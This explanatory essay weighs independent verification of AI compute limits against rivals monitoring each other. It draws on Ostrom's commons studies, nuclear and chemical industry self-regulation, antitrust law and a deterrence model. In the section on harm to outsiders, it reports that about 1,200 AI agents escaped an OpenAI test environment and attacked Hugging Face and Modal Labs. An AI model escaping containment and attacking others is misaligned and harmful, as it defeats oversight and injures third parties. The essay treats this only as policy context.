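# Third-Party Verification of AI Compute Use as a Substitute for Peer Monitoring

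## What does it mean to verify compute use?

Verifying compute use means checking an organisation's claims about how much computing work its AI models involved, whose chips did it, and whether it went into training a new model or running an existing one. In this field, "compute" means both that work and the hardware capacity to do it. Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips, lawmakers have tied duties to the amount of compute behind a model, and researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit compute outright. All of these measures depend on figures that come mostly from the companies subject to the rules.

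### Chips, training and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor built for the repetitive arithmetic of neural networks. The best-known kind, the graphics processing unit (GPU), began as a chip for drawing images. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the current era of AI to around 2010–2012, when researchers first used GPUs to train their systems. Developers of the largest models now link tens of thousands of chips with fast networking and house them in data centres, industrial buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, large by the standards of early 2024, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

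Those chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, a program works through enormous quantities of text or images and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. A training run takes vastly more compute than any one answer, but the answers add up. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business, now several years old, that inference made up 90% of its workload. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that favours an international agreement to restrain AI development. Its *Summary* of a longer report on checking such agreements points out that most chips that run AI can also train it. If a company says it uses its chips only for inference, a verifier therefore has to check that claim, and can't do so just by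 counting the chips.

The unit of compute is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one arithmetic step on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures work done, much as kilowatt-hours measure electricity used, while FLOP per second measures a cluster's speed, or capacity. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) distinguishes the two because a rule about training runs depends on the total over a period, while a cap on what a cloud company may supply to a customer depends on capacity. At full theoretical speed, a cluster that can perform 10^20 operations per second would take about twelve days to reach 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros), and a cluster a tenth of the size would take just under four months. Real clusters run below their theoretical speed and take longer. If a rule limits only cluster size, a developer can still train a large model by running a smaller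 cluster for longer.

Some developers, such as Google and Meta, own their chips, but most others rent them from cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, et al., 2024) uses the term "compute provider" for any firm that makes computing resources available for AI work, including firms that supply only their own staff. Otherwise, a large technology company could escape rules on providers by calling its training runs internal use. When a developer rents chips, the cloud company has a bill and a usage log, but perhaps nobody outside the developer has these records if it owns its chips.

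### What a rule on compute might require

A cap forbids training runs above some number of FLOP. A reporting duty allows training but requires the developer to tell the authorities when it exceeds a threshold. The US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set that threshold at 10^26 operations for most models. A customer ban stops providers from serving certain people or countries, either at all or beyond a certain quantity. A pause temporarily stops all large training runs.

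Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sort the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements, separating the rules of an agreement from the institution that applies them and from the technical means of checking compliance. The distinction matters because two agreements can contain the same rule but differ in whether anyone could tell that a party had broken it.

The evidence a checker needs depends on the rule. For a ban on certain customers, it must know who the customer is and who is behind it. For a reporting duty, it must check that the reported number is right and that the developer left out no runs. Caps and pauses are harder to verify because they require proof that no prohibited computing took place. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a Prover, which operates a computing cluster and tries to convince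 a Verifier that no undeclared jobs ran on it. Even complete success would cover only that cluster, so a developer could report truthfully on it and still break a pause by using a second cluster elsewhere.

### Monitoring, reporting, auditing, verifying, enforcing

People often confuse these five words when discussing AI rules. Arms control specialists have had decades to distinguish them, so their vocabulary is the better starting point.

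Monitoring means gathering information. UNIDIR and VERTIC's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute and a London research centre, counts both technical devices and human inspectors as means of monitoring, so a power meter on a data centre and a person counting its chips would both qualify. Reporting means passing information to an authority. Heim and colleagues distinguish it from record keeping, because a cloud company may store usage logs for its own purposes and hand them over only when a law or warrant requires it to.

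Auditing means having experts check records and practices against a claim or a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes audits in which outside experts check a developer's safety and security claims using deep access to non-public information. It says this access should cover compute allocation, model internals, governance records and interviews with staff.

Verifying goes further than collecting or examining information because it ends in a judgement. UNIDIR and VERTIC define it as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties are complying with an agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* places that judgement at the political level, above the technicians who collect the data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines verification more loosely,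 as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". For AI, the brief applies this definition to claims about a training run, the safety tests a developer performed, or the size and speed of the developer's computing resources. It adds that the check must not compromise the system's security or expose proprietary information.

The two definitions can require different evidence. A party could attest that "this run used 6 × 10^25 FLOP" under the UN brief's wording. A finding of compliance in the arms-control sense, such as "this developer kept within the limit," requires that statement plus some assurance that there were no other runs.

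Enforcement means acting on the finding, for example by cutting off a violator's access to chips. UNIDIR and VERTIC say plainly that verification cannot substitute for it. They do think verification can deter some cheating by itself, even when the system is far from perfect, because a cheater can never be sure of going undetected. But this works only on a party that minds getting caught. Their handbook also describes a rarer abuse, in which a violator passes the checks and then cites the result as evidence of compliance.

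### One claim, four checkers

Suppose that a developer, an invented company called Alder, states in December that it has trained nothing above 10^26 FLOP this year.

On its own, the statement is a self-report. Alder may attach a list of its training runs, with the largest at 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Alder is best placed to know the true figure but also has the most reason to misstate it. The number could also be wrong by mistake, because methods for counting training compute were still not fully standardised when Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews legal compute thresholds, including those in the EU AI Act and the revoked US order, and finds that none came with an independent technical way to confirm that the reported compute is accurate or that the developer disclosed every relevant run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board accepts self-reporting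 as one of the techniques a verification system could begin with, but holds that it does not replace outside oversight.

In peer monitoring, Birch, a rival under the same limit, does the checking. Birch can read Alder's papers, buy satellite pictures of its data centres and try its newest model. If the model seems too good for 6 × 10^25 FLOP, Birch has grounds for suspicion, though a better training algorithm would also explain the result. Birch cannot see Alder's logs, which Alder would be foolish to show a competitor. Birch also gains whenever the authorities restrain Alder, so the authorities have to discount what Birch tells them. When the peers are states, some can find out much more than others. The Arms Control Association observes that the United States has the technical means and the analysts to monitor its agreements itself, while many countries must rely on international organisations.

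If Alder rents its chips from a cloud company called Cedar, Cedar knows how many chips Alder used and for how long. Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably use billing records and basic technical data to estimate a job's compute and recognise large-scale training, without reading the customer's code. If Alder's total use of Cedar's chips is below 10^26 FLOP, no single run on them can have exceeded that amount. The UN brief describes a scheme in which the developer would notify a government or an international body before a large training run, and the provider would confirm the notification before releasing the chips.

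However, Cedar can see only the compute it supplies. Alder could split its work between two cloud companies, which is why *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* expects such checks to need a platform on which providers share information. Cedar also has a conflict of interest, because its revenue comes from customers like Alder. If Alder owned its chips, Cedar's role would fall to a department of Alder, and the supplier's check would become a self-report.

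The remaining possibility is an inspectorate that is not subject to the limit and does not compete with anyone who is. With the right powers, it can compare Alder's list of runs with every known provider's records of Alder's usage. It can also examine confidential material that Alder would never show to Birch. Brundage and colleagues argue for outside auditors largely because many of the details that matter are legitimately secret, so firms cannot be expected to publish everything, and because the record of other industries gives outsiders good reason to distrust firms that check their own work. They are writing about safety practices in general, but the reasoning also applies to compute. If Alder has chips that appear in nobody's records, though, the inspectorate will not find them by comparing records. Its independence also depends on how it is funded, since an auditor that relies on Alder's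 fees has a motive for leniency much like Cedar's.

### Why check compute?

Besides compute, a developer needs data, algorithms and skilled people, and a regulator could in principle monitor any of these. Sastry and colleagues argue for focusing on compute partly because of its importance. They report that the compute used to train notable AI models doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, and that developers kept paying for it because larger training runs reliably produced more capable systems. They also identify four properties that make compute practical to govern: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain.

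Sastry and colleagues rate all four inputs as high, medium or low on each property. They rate compute high on every property and no other input high on any. Data and algorithms do worst on detectability because both are easy to copy and hide, while talent does worst on quantifiability because nobody has a good way to measure how much of it a company has. These ratings are their judgements, not measurements, and some have held up better than others.

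Large compute clusters are detectable because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity, though Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner could hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site. It is easier to find out who bought a chip than where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company but had placed only 15% of the total in identified facilities. Epoch looked only for large sites that public sources could confirm, so a government with inspectors and intelligence services should do better.

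Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can keep others from using them, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Chips are also rival goods, meaning that two developers cannot use the same capacity at the same time.

According to the paper's summary, computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". That is fair for hardware, since anyone with access can count chips and look up their speed. The compute that went into a particular model is harder to measure because it also depends on how long and how intensively the chips were used. A footnote in the same paper treats it as a separate quantity. Much of the difficulty in verification lies in working out this quantity from the hardware.

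The supply chain is the property that has changed least since 2024. Two years later, Koopmanschap and Barten still find that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them, and that three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them. A verifier can therefore start with a short list of factories and track the chips from there.

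Verifying compute use requires checking what AI chips are doing, because their presence alone is not evidence of wrongdoing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* stresses that computing power is far more dual-use (suited to both harmless and dangerous ends) than fissile material. An inspector who finds ten thousand AI chips has learned very little, since the chips could be translating documents or training a forbidden model.

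### What compute records cannot show

Even if Alder's claim passes every check, its model may still be dangerous. Sastry and colleagues call training compute only a high-level proxy for what a model can do, and note that specialised systems have shown impressive abilities on far less compute than frontier models use. Better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given ability, so a threshold that once separated the strongest models from the rest becomes outdated. Changes that take little compute can also alter a model's behaviour after training, in some cases making it less safe.

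Usage records don't cover other matters that a regulator may care about more. Heim and colleagues say that a provider cannot currently confirm what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety evaluation, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Testing what a finished model can do is a separate task, and MIRI reports that as of 2026 AI capabilities were outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Compute records also don't show what happens to a model after it leaves the data center. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, so a thief who stole Alder's weights could run them on a cluster too small to fall under most of these rules.

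## When does peer monitoring work?

Some farming villages have used peer monitoring to police their own water and woodland for centuries, although in theory it ought to fail. Checking on a neighbour takes time and can cause bad feeling, while the whole group shares the benefit if the neighbour behaves, so a self-interested person would leave the job to somebody else. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) tried to explain how these villages succeeded.

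### The next farmer in line

Ostrom studied common-pool resources (CPRs), such as canals and forests. It is hard to keep people out of a CPR, and whatever one person takes is no longer available to others. The long-lived CPRs she studied include alpine pastures in Switzerland, mountain commons in Japan, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines.

Many irrigation systems share water by rotation. Each farmer opens his gate for a fixed turn, then closes it so that the next can begin. A farmer near the end of his turn would like a little more time, and the next farmer, already waiting nearby, would like to start early. Each deters the other from cheating by being there, and Ostrom points out that neither has to put extra resources into monitoring. The second farmer also knows from the rotation exactly where and when the first could cheat, and he would lose any water the first stole.

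Work rules can have the same effect. In one part of the Philippines, nine irrigation societies maintain a dam of bamboo poles, banana leaves, sand and rock, which the river destroys three or four times in some years. They divide the rebuilding into seven sections, each roughly proportional to the size of its work team, so each team can see the others' progress. Robert Siy, the researcher whose figures Ostrom uses, found that in 1980 a working member owed about 39 days of unpaid labour and attendance and missed about two.

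Ostrom thinks that when monitoring takes effort, the monitor gets a benefit that earlier theorists had missed, which is learning whether others are keeping the rules. Most people in her cases will keep a rule as long as most others do. A farmer who walks the canal and catches no one learns that his neighbours are complying, so he can keep complying without worrying that he is the only one. Theoretical models of repeated cooperation usually assume that everyone already has this information, but in a village someone has to collect it.

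From these cases, Ostrom drew eight "design principles" that she thinks help explain why the arrangements lasted. The fourth is that monitors "actively audit CPR [common-pool resource] conditions and appropriator behavior" and "are accountable to the appropriators or are the appropriators", where appropriators are the people who take from the resource. The fifth is that people who break the rules are likely to face "graduated sanctions" from other appropriators, from officials accountable to the appropriators, or from both. These penalties depend on the seriousness and circumstances of the offence.

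The fourth principle therefore allows a group to hire a monitor, provided he answers to the group. Spanish irrigators employed guards who kept part of the fines, and Japanese village detectives kept the sake they collected from offenders. Users could easily fire a guard who slacked, and they kept watching both the guards and each other. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a later restatement in the journal *Ecology and Society*, requires only that monitors be "at least partially" accountable. An outside monitor can fit Ostrom's model, but one who answers only to a distant government would not. No external authority enforced the rules from day to day in any of her long-lived cases.

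The first penalty in these systems is often small. Ostrom argues that even a small fine stops the offence and shows the offender that others who try the same thing will probably get caught. A heavy fine on a farmer who is already in trouble may only make him resentful. Repeat offenders face heavier penalties, up to banishment.

How much cheating a group can tolerate depends on how much damage it does. In the Japanese village of Yamanaka during the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone took wood illegally, and inspectors kept quiet because they expected the hardship to pass and the forest to survive. Shiwa, another Japanese village, could not be so lenient during a severe drought. A farmer who broke a dike would have gained precious water by depriving his neighbours, and even the guards were tempted. Monitoring took little effort in ordinary years, but during the drought, when farmers had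 the most to gain from stealing water, all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency was over.

Ostrom chose her cases because they had survived, which makes it hard to know whether failed commons had the same features. She calls her list of design principles speculative and does not claim that every principle is necessary. Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles* says that institutions with these features are usually absent where commons fail. This partly addresses the problem, but case histories can't separate the effect of monitoring from the effect of living in a friendly, well-organised village.

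### What happens in forests

Gibson, Williams and Ostrom (2005), in *Local Enforcement and Better Forests*, attempted that separation with data on groups of forest users. Their shorter conference paper, on 178 groups in about a dozen countries, gives the counts. Researchers recorded how often each group monitored and punished rule-breaking, from never to year-round, and asked the group how its forest had changed over time. Gibson and his colleagues then compared groups that were alike in social capital (how much members cooperated in the forest), in whether they had meetings and officials, or in how much members depended on the forest for food, timber and fuel.

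| Type of group | Good forest trend with infrequent enforcement | Good forest trend with frequent enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Low social capital | 19 of 60 (32%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |
| High social capital | 6 of 28 (21%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| No formal organisation | 11 of 67 (16%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Formal organisation | 14 of 25 (56%) | 30 of 46 (65%) |
| Low dependence on the forest | 7 of 24 (29%) | 17 of 26 (65%) |
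| High dependence on the forest | 17 of 61 (28%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |

Frequent enforcement was associated with better forests in every comparison. Cooperative groups did no better than uncooperative ones once enforcement was taken into account, which suggests that trust among members is a poor substitute for checking. But among formally organised groups, those with meetings and officials, enforcement made a difference of only nine percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

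Gibson and colleagues caution that, with few return visits, they could not tell whether good rules improve forests or healthy forests give people more reason to keep up their rules. Their regression with all four factors included only the 71 groups with complete data, and the effect of enforcement was not statistically significant (p = 0.132). The users also judged the condition of their own forests, and groups that patrol all year may be inclined to believe that their patrols work.

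The study is stronger evidence for enforcement in general than for enforcement by peers, because about a fifth of the groups were official agencies and the authors did not separate them from the villagers. They say their data do not settle how to divide the work between local people and government.

In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) studied who does the monitoring in 49 forest user groups in Ethiopia. Members played a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. Some players, called conditional cooperators, contribute more when others do. The researchers compared each group's share of conditional cooperators with survey answers about monitoring and with the state of the group's forest. Groups with more conditional cooperators managed their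 forests more successfully, and monitoring at their own expense was a key way these members got others to cooperate.

Ostrom's theory requires people like this, who will cooperate if others do and will spend time checking whether they are. But the result is a correlation, and living in a well-run group could also make people more cooperative.

In *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital*, a follow-up in Ethiopia, Rustagi narrowed the possible explanations by comparing trees that cattle eat with trees they avoid. The benefits he traced to formal rules and their enforcement appeared only among the young broadleaf trees that cattle eat, and were largest for the most vulnerable species. Better rain or soil should also have helped the conifers, which cattle avoid. He concludes that success needed both formal rules and civic-minded people willing to enforce them.

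### When an outsider writes the rule

If monitoring matters this much, the best policy might be a sensible rule enforced by a government inspector. *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 2000) tested a weak version of that policy in rural Colombia. EconPort's teaching handbook on experimental economics describes the set-up in *A Crowding out Experiment in Rural Colombia*. People in three villages decided how much time they would spend collecting firewood from a nearby forest. They had a table of payoffs and knew that heavy collection would erode the soil and foul the local water. In the coastal villages, where the wood came from mangroves, it would also reduce the number of fish.

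Cardenas and colleagues compared groups that could talk among themselves between decisions with groups that faced an outside limit on use and a small chance of inspection. The groups that talked did better. The limit did not leave people better off, although standard economic theory predicts that it should, because even a small risk of punishment makes overuse less attractive. People under the limit began to make more selfish choices, as if the rule had displaced the regard for others that they had shown without it, an effect economists call crowding out.

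The rule may have led people to think less about how much wood was fair to take and more about whether the inspector would catch them, which was unlikely. The experiment is a warning against weak outside enforcement, but it offers little evidence about inspectors who check often and can impose serious penalties. The result also may not apply well to companies, which could have less neighbourly restraint to begin with.

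### Two industries that policed themselves

Evidence from villages does not show whether large firms with lawyers and shareholders would behave the same way. The most encouraging example among such firms is American nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the companies that ran US reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff on loan from other operators, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO shares the grades privately with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant knows that peers have seen its grade.

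The political scientist Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that these companies cared so much about one another's plants because an accident at any reactor could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. Federal law also requires every operator to help pay the damages from a serious accident at another's plant once that plant's own insurance runs out. In INPO's early years, the companies risked little commercially by letting in engineers from other utilities, because most were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers.

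INPO also has the backing of a government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting the changes it wanted. After the NRC acted, INPO's president pressed the board of the plant's owner to change its senior management, and the owner's senior executives left. Rees attributes much of INPO's power to the threat of NRC action. American plants became safer over the following years, but the NRC also tightened its own supervision in that time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from peer review.

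The chemical industry had a similar reason to worry about its weakest members. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that required its members to adopt codes on pollution, safety and openness with local communities. The programme had no explicit sanctions for members that ignored the codes.

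Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using federal data on toxic emissions from US plants. They compared members with other chemical companies and found no evidence that membership had sped up improvement. If anything, members improved more slowly. The reputation that comes with membership is most valuable to a company with a poor record, and without inspections or penalties such a company could join without doing the required work. King and Lenox could detect the failure because the law already required every plant, member or not, to disclose its emissions.

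The contrast with INPO suggests that a shared reputation is not enough without sanctions, but it can't prove this because the industries also differed in other ways. The chemical industry had many more firms making very different products, and one company's leak was less likely to close other companies' factories.

### What the successful cases share

Where peer monitoring worked, rule-breaking took little effort to spot. In *Forest commons and local enforcement*, Chhatre and Agrawal (2008) studied 152 forests in nine countries. They drew on the same research programme as Gibson and colleagues, so their findings are not wholly independent. Stronger local enforcement, which they rated from zero to five, was associated with regrowth, and larger forests were more likely to have deteriorated. Strict enforcement still helped in large forests, but they point out that a small group of users would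 struggle to keep a close watch over the largest, which covered more than 5,000 hectares.

The watchers also had something to lose when others cheated. Ostrom told the forestry research centre CIFOR, in *Institutions should facilitate local forest governance*, that groups with a secure right to harvest from a forest were more likely to monitor it, a claim some policy analysts found absurd because harvesting removes trees. People who may take nothing from a forest have little reason to guard it. Ostrom's team found no evidence that officially designating a forest as a park, by itself, improved the density of its vegetation.

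Members also expected to deal with one another for a long time. The farmers in Ostrom's cases worked the same plots year after year and expected their children to inherit them, so a reputation for cheating would have done them lasting harm. No large differences in wealth, skill or ethnicity divided them. A nuclear operator is in a similar position because it can't move its reactor or easily leave the business. The evidence for this condition is weaker than for the others because all of Ostrom's groups were stable, which left her no unstable ones to compare them with.

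Finally, cheaters had reason to fear the consequences, and more reason when they had more to gain. Chhatre and Agrawal found that when nobody enforced the rules, forests with higher commercial value were less likely to regrow. Under strict enforcement, the chance of regrowth rose with commercial value, but fell among the most valuable forests in the sample. Enforcement strong enough to protect firewood may not protect expensive timber. Shiwa's villagers faced the same problem with water, and solved it only by mobilizing every man in the village.

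### Compute as a commons

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies Ostrom's eight principles to five resources AI depends on: data, compute, models, shared knowledge such as benchmarks, and energy. He uses "commons" to mean an arrangement in which a defined community pools a resource and makes its own rules for using it. Under his version of the fourth principle, monitors who answer to that community could audit members' use of compute and energy.

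Compute fits Ostrom's theory only partly. Chips are rival goods, so one member's use leaves less for the rest, but it is easy to keep others from using them, unlike Ostrom's canals and forests. Garrido-Merchán avoids this problem by defining a commons as any resource that careless use or neglect would degrade, even if it is easy to keep people out. He accepts that private control is therefore the natural outcome for compute, and that pooling becomes "the exception that must be deliberately constructed and defended".

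The exceptions he finds are mostly public. The US National AI Research Resource is meant to give researchers access to federally supported computing and data. EuroHPC pools publicly owned supercomputers across European countries and, under a 2024 amendment, offers some of that capacity for AI training. Neither lets its users govern themselves in Ostrom's sense. In the US program, administrators decide who is eligible and how much computing time each user gets.

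Garrido-Merchán judges monitoring to be strong in the compute layer, mainly because compute is easy to measure. The rating, which he describes as a qualitative map, rests on his reading of the literature. It also concerns a different kind of monitoring from the farmer's. In a shared computing centre, staff can read everyone's usage from a meter, so users don't need to watch one another. The rating therefore supports checks by a compute provider more than checks by rivals, especially rivals with separate clusters, who don't draw on a common stock.

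He finds graduated sanctions much less developed, both for compute and for AI resources generally. One of his examples is federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model while each keeps its data on its own machines. The others can expel a member that sends in corrupted updates, but they have no milder penalty to impose first, such as a small fine.

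## When must an outside verifier replace rivals watching each other?

AI developers and rival states lack several of the advantages that let villagers and reactor operators police one another. Six conditions count in favour of giving the job to an outsider:

1. Peers cannot see the use that the rule limits.
2. Looking closely enough to see it would reveal trade or military secrets.
3. Each peer bears the cost of its own watching, while all of them share the benefit.
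4. The peers are few and could collude, or competition law keeps them from exchanging the data.
5. The harm from a breach falls mainly on people outside the group.
6. One undetected breach could be decisive.

Not all of these conditions have to hold. Invisible use and secrecy keep rivals from learning how others use compute, while the other conditions give them reasons to ignore cheating, leave it unreported or cheat first.

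### What rivals cannot see, or will not show

Developers can only guess at a rival's compute from outside, as Birch did with Alder. As early as 2020, OpenAI published a summary of a report on how outsiders could check claims about AI. One of its questions was whether a developer could verify that its competitors weren't cutting corners to gain an advantage. The suggested remedies included third-party auditing and very precise measurement of the compute used in a single project.

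States cannot easily learn from satellites or spies what the chips inside a building are doing. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that on-site inspectors who can question staff and examine hardware could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. This supports the case for on-site access more than the case for independent inspectors, since a rival's engineers would see just as much if the developer let them in.

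No developer is likely to let rivals inspect its training logs, because logs that show how much compute a run used can also show which methods worked. An outside verifier has no competing product to improve and can publish only the finding that the developer kept within the limit. But it can still leak information, and companies and states know this. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the treaty against biological weapons because of concerns about proprietary information. The United States turned down that draft in 2001 even though the inspectors would have come from a neutral international body.

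### Who pays for the watching?

Suppose a thorough check on one developer costs $10 million and spares each of its five rivals an expected loss of $4 million. Together the rivals would gain $20 million, but any one that paid for the check alone would lose a net $6 million, so each waits for another to pay. Developers have no equivalent of the irrigators' rotation, which puts a watcher in place at no extra cost.

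Rivals could split the cost of a verifier, as villages did when they hired guards. The cost of monitoring is therefore a reason to pool the work, but it doesn't by itself mean that the monitor must be independent. Cost also matters less between two great powers than among many companies. If only the United States and China are worth watching, each gets most of the benefit of its own surveillance and has good reason to pay for it.

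### Collusion and competition law

A small group of rivals with shared investors or customers may find it more comfortable to overlook breaches than to report them. Cooperation on safety can also turn into an agreement to do less. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, a French report on the legal risks of an AI slowdown, describes carmakers that worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to go beyond what the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars.

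American law creates a further difficulty because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a restriction on output. The court would then probably hold the agreement illegal, however good the safety reasons, unless it saw the slowdown as part of a legitimate joint project. In that case, it would weigh the slowdown's benefits against the harm to competition.

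Four consumers brought such a claim on 18 September 2026, when they sued OpenAI, Google, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and Anthropic, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press coverage, and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

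Current and former antitrust officials doubt that developers need an exemption to cooperate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* gives their reasons, including a 2014 government statement that companies may share technical information about cyberattacks, but cautions that this statement does not necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development or on output. A developer's planned compute use comes close to forecasting its output, so rivals would be unwise to assume they can freely share those plans. Lawyers were still debating the wider question in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether an agreed slowdown needs special protection.

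With an outside verifier, developers could report their compute use without showing it to rivals, but this would not make the limit itself any more lawful. In 2003 the European Commission fined a Swiss consultancy, AC-Treuhand, a token 1,000 euros for helping to run a cartel among makers of organic peroxides, chemicals used in plastics. The firm had collected and audited the members' sales figures so that each could trust the others to keep to their shares. Cartels need verification as much as safety pacts do, so competition law favours a limit set by a legislature and checked by a legally accountable verifier over a private agreement with a private verifier.

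### When outsiders bear the harm

AI developers have less to lose from one another's accidents than the owners of American reactors did. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment at OpenAI. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Holland & Knight. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names a second victim, Modal Labs. OpenAI's main competitors lost little by comparison.

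Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks every leading developer should behave as if the incident had happened to it. That would bring the industry closer to the attitude of the reactor owners, but a liability law encouraged the owners to think that way.

Two states that both want to keep building AI could also agree to a lenient limit or excuse each other's breaches, and the rest of the world would share the danger. Countries without large AI industries have the strongest reason to want an international verifier, and most could not monitor the two states themselves.

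### How likely must detection be?

Whether a breach could be decisive matters because deterrence depends on future penalties. A simple repeated-game model makes the connection precise. Suppose the parties to an agreement decide each year whether to comply. A party gains *g* in each year it cheats. Others catch it with probability *p*. If caught, it loses *L* every year from the next year on, perhaps because suppliers cut off its chips. The discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the party values next year compared with this one.

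Losing *L* every year from next year on costs the party *dL* + *d*²*L* + *d*³*L* and so on, which adds up to *dL*/(1 − *d*). The party expects to suffer that loss with probability *p*, so it complies if

*g* ≤ *d* · *p* · *L* / (1 − *d*).

The same condition applies whether a party would cheat once or keep cheating until caught. If the yearly gain equals the yearly loss, *p* must be at least (1 − *d*)/*d*.

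| Discount factor *d* | Detection needed if *L* = *g* | Detection needed if *L* = 2*g* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 13% |
| 0.7 | 43% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.4 | impossible | 75% |

In a hypothetical case, rivals would catch a breach 15% of the time, and an inspectorate with good access would catch it 40% of the time. If the penalty (*L*) equals the gain from cheating (*g*), monitoring by rivals is enough to deter a breach at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.8, only the inspectorate is enough. At 0.5, neither is, although the inspectorate would be if the penalty were three times the gain. An outside verifier therefore makes the difference in a middle range of discount factors. Patient parties may not need one, and very impatient parties need heavier penalties as well.

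When a race can be won decisively, parties behave as if they were impatient. A penalty deters only if somebody can still impose it, and a developer or state that has won outright may be beyond punishment. If the race has a chance *h* of ending this way each year, future losses count only if it is still going, so the discount factor *d* shrinks to *d*(1 − *h*). With *d* = 0.9, a 20% yearly chance of a decisive win cuts the effective discount factor to 0.72 and raises the necessary detection rate from 11% to 39%. If the yearly chance is 45%, even certain detection is not enough. The prize for winning also raises *g*, which makes deterrence harder still.

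How much a party discounts later penalties depends on its own beliefs. A Lawfare essay critical of the US–China race describes the participants as convinced that whoever wins will rule the world. People who believe this will discount later penalties whether or not they are right. Slow detection also makes penalties carry less weight, because each year of delay multiplies the expected loss by *d* again.

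The model omits several complications, including false alarms. If a verifier wrongly accused an honest party in 2% of its quarterly checks, and every accusation ended the agreement permanently, the agreement would last twelve and a half years on average even if nobody cheated. Permanent penalties are also hard to believe, because those who impose them may lose the benefits of cooperation too, and a cheater can hope they will relent. The gain from cheating also varies, as it did for Shiwa's farmers in the drought. Finally, people within a company may act independently. An engineer may break a limit by mistake, or report a boss who breaks it on purpose.

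Most importantly, the model leaves out every motive for compliance except fear. Conditional cooperators, such as Ostrom's farmers, comply as long as others do, so a report that nobody has cheated is valuable to them in itself. A verifier that detects too little cheating to deter a determined cheat may still reassure parties that would rather comply.

### Auditors who reviewed each other

From the late 1970s, American accounting firms that audited listed companies had their work reviewed by other firms, usually every three years. Reviewers could read a firm's working papers, so lack of access wasn't the problem. But by 2001 only five very large firms remained, none of which had ever failed a review, and investors bore most of the harm from a bad audit. Around the end of that year, Deloitte & Touche gave Arthur Andersen a clean report. Andersen's client Enron, an energy company that had hidden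 its debts, had just collapsed.

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) through the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, and the board's inspectors visit the largest accounting firms every year. Firms still review one another's audits of private companies, where fewer outside investors depend on the result.

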